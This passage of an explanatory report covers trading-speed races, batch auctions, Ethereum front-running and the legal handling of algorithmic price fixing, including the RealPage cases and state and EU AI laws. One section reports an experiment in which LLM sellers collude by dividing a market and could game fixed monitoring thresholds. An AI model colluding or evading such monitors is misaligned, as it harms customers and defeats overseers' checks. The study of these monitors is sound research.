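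A's lead still matters if the news arrives so late in the interval that only A can react before it closes. With an interval of a tenth of a second and a lead of one microsecond, this happens with one news item in 100,000. In the earlier example of ten firms competing for $10 million a year, a firm with that lead could have taken nearly all of it. In batch auctions, the same lead would be worth about $100 a year, far less than the cost of a faster cable.

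Shorter intervals protect less. *Libra* (2019) gives a formula for the slower trader's chance of winning, assuming that two traders in the same batch are equally likely to win:

chance = ½ × (interval − delay) / interval

On an ordinary exchange, a trader who is one millisecond slower than a rival never wins the race to trade. If the exchange instead collects orders and processes them together at intervals, the slower trader's chance of winning is 25% with a two-millisecond interval, 33% with three milliseconds and 49.5% with a tenth of a second. But long intervals also have a cost, because prices go out of date while traders wait. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the total cost as U-shaped, with the best interval somewhere in the middle.

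Batch auctions might also make crashes less severe. Jagannathan shows in *Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* that, for a given sequence of orders, matching once a second produces nearly the same prices as continuous trading, while matching once a minute significantly reduces the severity of crashes. This is only weak evidence of what would happen, though, because traders would probably send different orders under different rules.

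### What happened in Taiwan

The closest thing to a full-scale test was a change in the opposite direction by the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which held an auction about every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading on March 23, 2020. The Taiwan Monthly, the exchange's bulletin, explained that the major markets elsewhere already traded continuously and that the change should improve efficiency and transparency.

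*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares the shares of 100 large Taiwanese companies with similar Korean ones. After Taiwan switched to continuous trading, market makers' losses from prices moving against them just after a trade rose by 36.4%, as the theory of the speed race predicts. The rest of what market makers charge, which covers their other costs and profits, fell by 10.9%. Overall, investors paid 5.1% more to trade. Trading costs rose for heavily traded shares, while the two effects canceled out for thinly traded ones. Prices became more efficient by some measures and less efficient by others.

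Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same event. The firm, a market maker, compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and found that continuous trading more than doubled the number of shares on offer near the market price, saved investors at least 550 million Taiwan dollars a year and reduced volatility by 18%. Taiwan's volatility actually fell by 5.5%, and about two thirds of the 18% comes from assuming that it would otherwise have risen as much as Hong Kong's did. The savings estimate is also indirect, because the firm inferred trading costs from price moves over two minutes.

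Indriawan and colleagues have the stronger evidence on costs, because they estimated the spread for each share and excluded from their main comparison February, March and April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting every market. But they studied only one switch on one exchange, and its five-second interval is 50 times as long as the one Budish and colleagues suggest. Results for shorter intervals are mixed. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) cites a study by Zhang and Ibikunle in which auctions lasting less than a second reduced market makers' losses to better-informed traders but widened the gap between bid and asking prices and made prices less efficient.

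Citadel Securities also objects that traders in a batch auction cannot see firm offers before they trade and must wait to learn whether their orders succeeded, which makes arbitrage harder. It adds that if too few shares are for sale and the exchange divides them in proportion to order size, traders have a reason to ask for more than they want. The wait matters much less if auctions are a tenth of a second apart than if they are five seconds apart, but the incentive to exaggerate doesn't depend on the interval.

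### Why exchanges keep the race going

Trading volume rose in Taiwan after the switch, and exchanges earn more when volume rises. Many also sell faster connections. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) reports that American stock exchanges earn only about a hundredth of a cent per share from each side of a trade, but collect more than $1 billion a year for fast connections and similar services.

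Budish and two co-authors modeled what would happen if one exchange switched to the new design. It would attract traders and make a profit. Other exchanges would then copy it, competition would drive trading fees to zero, and nobody would pay for speed anymore. Exchanges that foresee this may all keep the old design, much as the pricing programs learned not to undercut each other. Budish concludes that a regulator might not have to order every exchange to change, because getting one to switch could be enough. Jagannathan is less sure that economists understand why exchanges are reluctant, and calls for market experiments to find out what academic research may be missing.

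*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reports that no major exchange had yet adopted frequent batch auctions, though some had tried related ideas. Cboe Europe and the German trading system Xetra run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. In the United States, IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. This doesn't change who arrives first, but it gives the exchange time to update certain orders that track the market price before a fast trader can trade against them at the old price.

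A delay on one exchange may also shift the problem to another. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a speed bump concentrates informed trading on the faster exchange, whose market makers would then bear more of the losses.

### Selling a place in line

Something similar happened on Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared record kept by many computers). Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. Many pending transactions are visible before they enter a block, and trading bots search them for opportunities.

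Suppose an automated exchange on Ethereum holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, and sets its price so that multiplying the two amounts always gives the same result. A customer who spends $10,000 should get about 91 tokens. A bot that sees the order coming can spend $10,000 first and take those 91 tokens. The customer then gets only 76, and the bot sells its tokens back for about $11,800. Ignoring fees, the bot has made about $1,800 by trading immediately before and after the customer.

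Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) documented the resulting contest in *Flash Boys 2.0*. The operators who assembled blocks usually put the transactions with the highest fees first, so bots kept raising their fees to outbid one another. The bidding clogged the network, and even losing transactions took up space in blocks. In 2021 the organization Flashbots introduced a private auction in which bots submitted sealed bids for a place in the block and losers paid nothing. That removed much of the waste, but the bots still profited at customers' expense.

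Competition then shifted to whole blocks. Since 2022, most of the operators who add blocks have sold the job of filling them to specialized "block builders", who gather transactions from bots and customers and bid for each block. A builder that frequently wins attracts more bots, and their profitable transactions let it bid more for the next block. *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (Öz, Sui et al., 2024) found that about 90% of blocks went through this auction, and that three builders produced 80% of those between October 2023 and March 2024. The redesign replaced a wasteful contest among many bots with a more orderly one that a few companies dominated.

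Ethereum also shows why batch auctions need a single price. Its blocks divide time into intervals, but transactions within a block execute one after another at different prices, so traders compete for position within the block instead of speed. If the bot and the customer had traded in one batch at a single price, the bot would have earned nothing because it would have bought and sold at the same price.

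### Taxing the unwanted behavior

A government can leave the trading rules alone and tax the behavior it dislikes. In August 2012, France introduced a 0.2% tax on purchases of shares in large French companies. The speed race costs investors about 50 pence on a £10,000 trade in London, while a 0.2% tax on that trade would be £20. Such a tax would have to be very effective at stopping the race to be worthwhile for investors.

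The French tax was poorly suited to that purpose. It applied to a buyer's net daily purchases, so a firm that resold all its purchases the same day owed nothing. *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* (Colliard and Hoffmann, 2017) found no support for the idea that the tax improved the market by changing who traded. Trading volume fell, which made shares harder to trade, although ownership shifted toward long-term investors. A government that wanted revenue or longer-term shareholders might still consider the tax a success.

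Taiwan's experience also suggests that a transaction tax cannot replace better trading rules. Sellers there paid a 0.3% tax, and market makers paid half that, both before and after the exchange abandoned batch auctions. Market makers' losses to better-timed trades still rose after the change.

France and Italy also taxed high-frequency traders who canceled too many orders. In the speed race, the firm that cancels is the one with the outdated offer, so the tax can fall on that firm and spare the traders who rush to accept the offer before it is canceled.

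Italy's stock exchange had already tried something similar in April 2012, with a fee for traders who sent many more orders than they completed. Friederich and Payne found in *Order-to-Trade Ratios and Market Liquidity* (2015) that the number of shares on offer collapsed and large trades moved prices more, although the gap between the best bid and asking price did not change. In 2013, the Italian government introduced a tax on orders that traders changed or canceled within half a second, which a program could avoid by waiting slightly longer.

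### Penalties for AI sellers

An overseer of AI agents can write rules into the environment where the agents interact. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated market with two LLM sellers and two products. Each seller decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. In earlier experiments of this kind, LLM sellers had learned to divide the market, with each making a different product.

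A simple version shows why dividing the market is profitable. Suppose one seller can make a unit of product A for $40 and a unit of product B for $50, and the other seller's costs are reversed. Each product's price is $100 minus the number of units of it that the two sellers make. If they compete in both products, the price of each is about $63 and each seller earns $722 a round. If each seller makes only the product it can make for $40, the price rises to $70 and each earns $900 a round, which is $178 more.

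The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, the sellers simply tried to maximize profit. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion, market division and holding back output. In the third, a public "governance graph" listed the states a seller could be in and what would move it from one to another. A seller started as active and could receive a warning, then fines, then a temporary suspension from the market. It could also regain good standing by spreading its output across both products.

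A program that did not use an LLM checked for signs of collusion, such as one seller dominating a product. Another part of the system applied the penalties and recorded them in a log that nobody could rewrite. Each round, the sellers read a notice with their own status, their rival's status and advice on how to recover. The system never changed the sellers' production decisions.

As with a fine for cutting safety, the fine times the chance of receiving it has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule. The lowest fine was 35% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. In the simple version above, that is $315, which deters a seller only if they are fined in more than 56% of the rounds in which the sellers divide the market. The next fine was 75%, or $675, which deters them if they are fined in more than about 26% of those rounds.

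Each set of rules had 90 runs, spread over GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three possible pairs of them. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe):

| Rules | Average score | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 71% | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 69% | 44% |
| Governance graph | 1.8 | 24% | 6% |

The graph lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The written ban had no reliable effect. It seemed to help with two Grok sellers, whose score fell from 3.2 to 2.4, but the score for two GPT-5 Mini sellers rose from 2.9 to 3.6. The ban included a warning that someone might be monitoring the sellers, but nothing happened to those who ignored it.

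The threat of penalties alone was not enough, since the system penalized or warned sellers in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices included instructions to diversify products, which lowers the collusion score, while the written ban only prohibited market division. A test with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the instructions from that of the fines.

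Such a graph can be used outside a laboratory only if someone controls the market. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three levels of shared governance. A company can impose a graph on its own agents, and a marketplace can make it a condition of entry. On the open internet, sellers who dislike the penalties can trade elsewhere.

### What the rule does not measure

The sellers in the simple version could also raise prices without dividing the market. If each makes 13.75 units of both products, the price rises to $72.50, higher than under market division, and each seller earns $756, still more than the $722 from competing. Their collusion score would be 0, because neither seller specializes or dominates a product. The monitoring program also checked for sellers whose output stayed too similar for several rounds, but sellers might avoid detection by varying their amounts.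 Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. The sellers' combined profits were 16% lower with the graph than without rules, but that figure includes the fines, so we can't tell from it how much customers gained.

A penalty can also discourage something useful that accompanies the harm. When the sellers divide the market, each product comes from whoever can make it most cheaply. If they split both products evenly instead, half of all units cost $10 more to make. Italy's exchange fee was meant to reduce excess orders, but it also reduced the offers that investors rely on. In the token market described earlier, the charge for text drove out accuracy.

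An overseer can revise a rule when participants find a way around it, and a public graph makes every revision easy to see. But publishing exact thresholds shows sellers how much they can do without crossing them. The overseer can guard against this by judging the rule by something it does not reward or penalize. If concentration falls but customers pay as much as before, the sellers have probably adapted to the measure, and the overseer needs a different rule.

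## Who can be held to account when nobody chose the outcome?

A better rule protects future customers but does not settle who should answer for harm already done. Courts usually look for a person or company that intended the harm, agreed to it or was careless, but there may be no such party when everyone behaved reasonably. The problem is clearest in pricing, because American law has dealt with it there for decades.

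### Why price fixing requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Suppose two gas stations face each other across a road, and both charge $4.00 a gallon when competition would bring the price down to $3.60. The owners committed a crime if they agreed on $4.00 by phone, but they broke no law if each just read the other's sign and expected the other to match any cut within the hour. Drivers pay the extra 40 cents either way. The Supreme Court held in 1954 that parallel behavior does not by itself prove an agreement.

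One reason for this tolerance is that honest competitors also change their prices together, as gas stations do when the wholesale price of gasoline rises. Another, which Breyer pointed out, is that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its rivals will react. A judge who told the two owners to compete harder would have to say what price was low enough.

In 2007 the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the start of a lawsuit, requiring plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement and not just parallel prices. That is especially hard when algorithms set the prices, because the best evidence is inside the sellers' software, and plaintiffs usually see it only if the judge lets the case go ahead. In an analysis of its own pricing bill, the California Legislature noted that courts applying federal law had often dismissed such cases at this stage.

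### The RealPage cases

RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords who compete with one another. Federal prosecutors sued the company in August 2024 and later added six property managers. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) argues that each landlord, through its contract with RealPage, agreed to share confidential data such as signed leases and renewal offers. It argues that the landlords also agreed to align their prices, because they knew the software was designed to do that. RealPage and landlords had talked about a rising tide raising all ships, and the software had "guardrails" that overrode its own model in ways that tended to push rents up.

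The argument depends on the landlords sharing one vendor. If each landlord had bought a different program, and each program had learned separately that undercutting doesn't pay, prosecutors would have had no common contract or pooled data to cite.

Under the settlement, RealPage's software can no longer use competitors' private data to calculate rents. RealPage can still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. Existing models cannot use locations more specific than a state, and future models trained on private data cannot distinguish places within the country. Limits on price changes must be symmetrical, so a landlord who lets the software raise a rent by at most 5% must also let it cut the rent by 5%. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The settlement lasts seven years, according to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic Pricing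 Under Pressure*, but can end after four if the department thinks further oversight is unnecessary.

A federal judge approved the Justice Department's antitrust deal with RealPage in May 2026, Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, and ten states that had sued alongside the federal government did not join the deal, according to Rico (2025).

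Renters got money from separate class actions. On October 15, 2026, a court in Tennessee approved 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359.9 million in total, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the renters' law firms. Multifamily Dive reported that the landlords in the second batch of settlements did not admit fault either. Five attorneys general can still seek fines and court orders, but no further damages for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

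The defendants have paid a lot, but no verdict has settled whether landlords who knowingly use the same software have made an illegal agreement. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has canceled the March 2027 date for a trial in Washington, D.C., that might have settled the question.

Opinions differ on how much the federal settlement will change. The law firm Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* tells landlords that they can carry on mostly as usual. A critic quoted by Common Dreams calls the deal a sham because software can also fix prices using public data. Both have a point. The settlement cuts off the flow of confidential data between landlords, which matters if that data kept rents high. But in laboratory experiments, pricing programs kept prices high when they could see only their rivals' prices, and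 rents advertised online are public.

### What California and New York changed

California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as technology that two or more people use and that processes competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it also forbids coercing anyone to adopt its recommended price (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 16729*, 2026).

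California's law probably makes little illegal that wasn't already, according to Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms*, because it still requires a conspiracy or coercion. The larger change is to lawsuits. Plaintiffs need only allege facts that make an agreement plausible, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, and no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. More plaintiffs should therefore get to see the software, though they will still lose if the sellers acted independently.

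New York went further, but only for housing. Its law, in effect since December 15, 2025, made it an offense in itself for landlords to set rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge* notes that the ban on pooling landlords' data covers all kinds of data, so using public data is no defense.

RealPage sued, arguing that the law restricts lawful advice and so violates the First Amendment. On September 29, 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the provision on landlords. Devlin explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which a state can restrict only if the restriction reasonably fits its goal. The judge called the decision a "close call". New York has asked her to reconsider, and RealPage opposes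 the request.

| Rule | What it forbids | Does it reach public data? | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Agreements that restrain trade | Yes, if there is an agreement | In force |
| RealPage settlement | Calculating rents from competitors' private data | No | In force for RealPage |
| California's AB 325 | Shared pricing software used in a conspiracy or with coercion | Yes | In force |
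| New York's rent law | Setting rents on the advice of software that coordinates landlords | Yes | Partly blocked |

Of the four rules, the New York law comes closest to dealing with a pressure that has no culprit, but it is also the one in legal trouble. Even this law applies only when sellers share a tool. None of the rules clearly covers sellers whose separate programs have each learned to keep prices high.

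### Making large firms look for harm

A legislature can also give a company a duty that does not depend on fault. Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess how their design, algorithms and the way people use them contribute to harms such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections and public health. They must then reduce the risks they find, even when users cause the harm, and pay for an independent audit.

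The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

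Platforms have published risk assessments and audits since late 2024, so outsiders now have documents to criticize. Penalties have come more slowly. The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges and poor access to data, not for a bad risk assessment. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from features such as endless scrolling. The AI Act's enforcement powers are four months old, too new to judge.

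But each company assesses only its own contribution. Suppose five apps competing for teenagers' attention each keep them awake 15 minutes longer. Each company could honestly report a small effect, while the teenagers lose an hour and a quarter of sleep. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this by requiring a yearly public report on the main risks across all the large platforms, but no company has to answer for the total. The AI Act has a related gap. It ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so harm from thousands of ordinary agents reacting to one another fits its definition poorly.

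### Making a named person answer

In Britain, banks have had to name the individuals responsible for particular areas of their business since 2016, and most other financial firms have had to since 2019. When a firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalize the senior manager in charge of that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Bank of England expects banks that trade by algorithm to make a senior manager responsible for that trading. Separate rules require trading firms to test their algorithms, limit the size of orders, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once.

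In 2023 regulators fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620. He had not made sure that a supplier was ready for the bank's 2018 move to a new computer system, which locked many customers out of their accounts. This is a useful precedent for AI because the manager had to answer for a system that another company ran. In 2024 regulators fined Citigroup's London trading business £61.6 million after a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest.

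Both cases involved a failure inside one firm. If 100 firms' algorithms all classify the same announcement as bad news and sell, each senior manager may be able to show that the tests were sound and the limits held. Regulators could narrow this accountability gap by including, among the reasonable steps expected of managers, finding out how many other firms use the same model. A manager might then be held accountable for ignoring the model's widespread use, but still not for the other 99 firms' actions.

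### Putting a public body in charge of the whole

After the 2008 financial crisis, several countries each made a committee responsible for the stability of the whole financial system. Britain's Financial Policy Committee can act without first finding someone at fault.

In September 2022, the price of British government bonds fell sharply. Many pension funds had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to these bonds, and their lenders demanded more collateral. The funds sold bonds to raise cash, which lowered the price again and led to more demands. Each fund was meeting its obligations. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds. The following March, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that such funds keep enough in reserve to survive a rise in interest rates of at least 2.5 percentage points.

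The committee was in charge of the whole system and had examined this kind of borrowing in 2018, but the crisis still happened. It also could not simply order the funds to change. Many of them were based in Ireland and Luxembourg, whose regulators introduced their own, slightly stricter requirement in 2024. A committee like this does not compensate people who lost money, so it is better suited to changing a process than to deciding who should pay for the losses.

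Outside finance, no institution has comparable responsibility for the combined effects of AI agents. The federal bills before Congress would create a regulator for advanced models, but its job would be narrower.

### Slipping under the threshold

All these duties need a boundary, and companies can adapt to it. In regulatory arbitrage, a company changes its product, structure or location to come under a lighter rule. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies may split up or rebrand AI systems that a law classes as high-risk, without making them much safer. The harm then moves to where regulators aren't looking, while compliance appears to improve.

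The argument is plausible, but Paz does not show how often AI companies behave this way. A companion paper, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, uses data on engineering students who drop out. French labor law provides better evidence that thresholds change behavior. Many obligations begin when a company has 50 employees, and the economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found unusually many companies just below that size.

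An AI developer could do something similar by ending a training run at 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the EU's threshold, and letting the model reason for longer when it answers. The AI Act allows the Commission to apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable. Such discretion makes a rule harder to dodge, but it leaves companies less sure in advance whether the rule applies to them.

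### Do governments race to the bottom?

American credit card regulation is a clear case of governments weakening their rules to attract companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers in other states the interest rate allowed in its home state. South Dakota then removed its limit on interest rates, and Citibank moved its card business there. Delaware soon passed a similar law to attract banks. Other states that kept their limits could not apply them to cards from these banks.

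By contrast, California set stricter car emissions standards than the rest of the country, and more than a dozen states later adopted them. Carmakers also had reason to build cleaner cars for everyone. Suppose a cleaner exhaust costs $100 and a company sells 100,000 cars in California and 900,000 elsewhere. Putting the cleaner exhaust in every car costs $90 million more than putting it only in the California cars. If making two versions costs more than that, the company will sell the clean version everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls it the "Brussels effect" when European Union rules spread this way.

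The main difference between the two cases is that the interest limit depended on where the bank was, while the emission standard depended on where the customer was. Banks could therefore escape the limit by moving, but a carmaker could escape the standard only by giving up California's buyers. The AI Act resembles the emission standard in this respect, because it covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

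Strict AI rules may not spread to other markets, because software companies can often block a product in one region cheaply. Meta did this in 2024, when it withheld a new model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Rules about how a company trains and secures a model are more likely to spread, since training the same model twice would be expensive. European governments also face competitive pressure. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, as part of a package meant to help European companies compete.

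On this evidence, a general race to the bottom in AI law is a risk but not an established fact. It is most likely where a company's location determines whether a rule applies, or where leaving a market costs the company little.

### Three state laws on frontier AI

So far, American states have mostly copied one another's laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

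New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The legislature passed a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul had it brought closer to California's law before she signed it. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

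California's approach spread, and both later laws added to it. That is evidence against a race to the bottom among these states, though New York's original bill shows that copying can also weaken a stricter proposal, bringing it closer to the existing standard.

These laws make it easier to hold one developer to account than to deal with the pressure on all of them. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A slow loss of human control spread over thousands of companies would not count. Each developer also writes its own framework. If it weakens the framework because a rival has done so, California requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A regulator who compared these documents could see that every developer had dropped the same precaution in the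 same year and still find that all of them had complied with the law.
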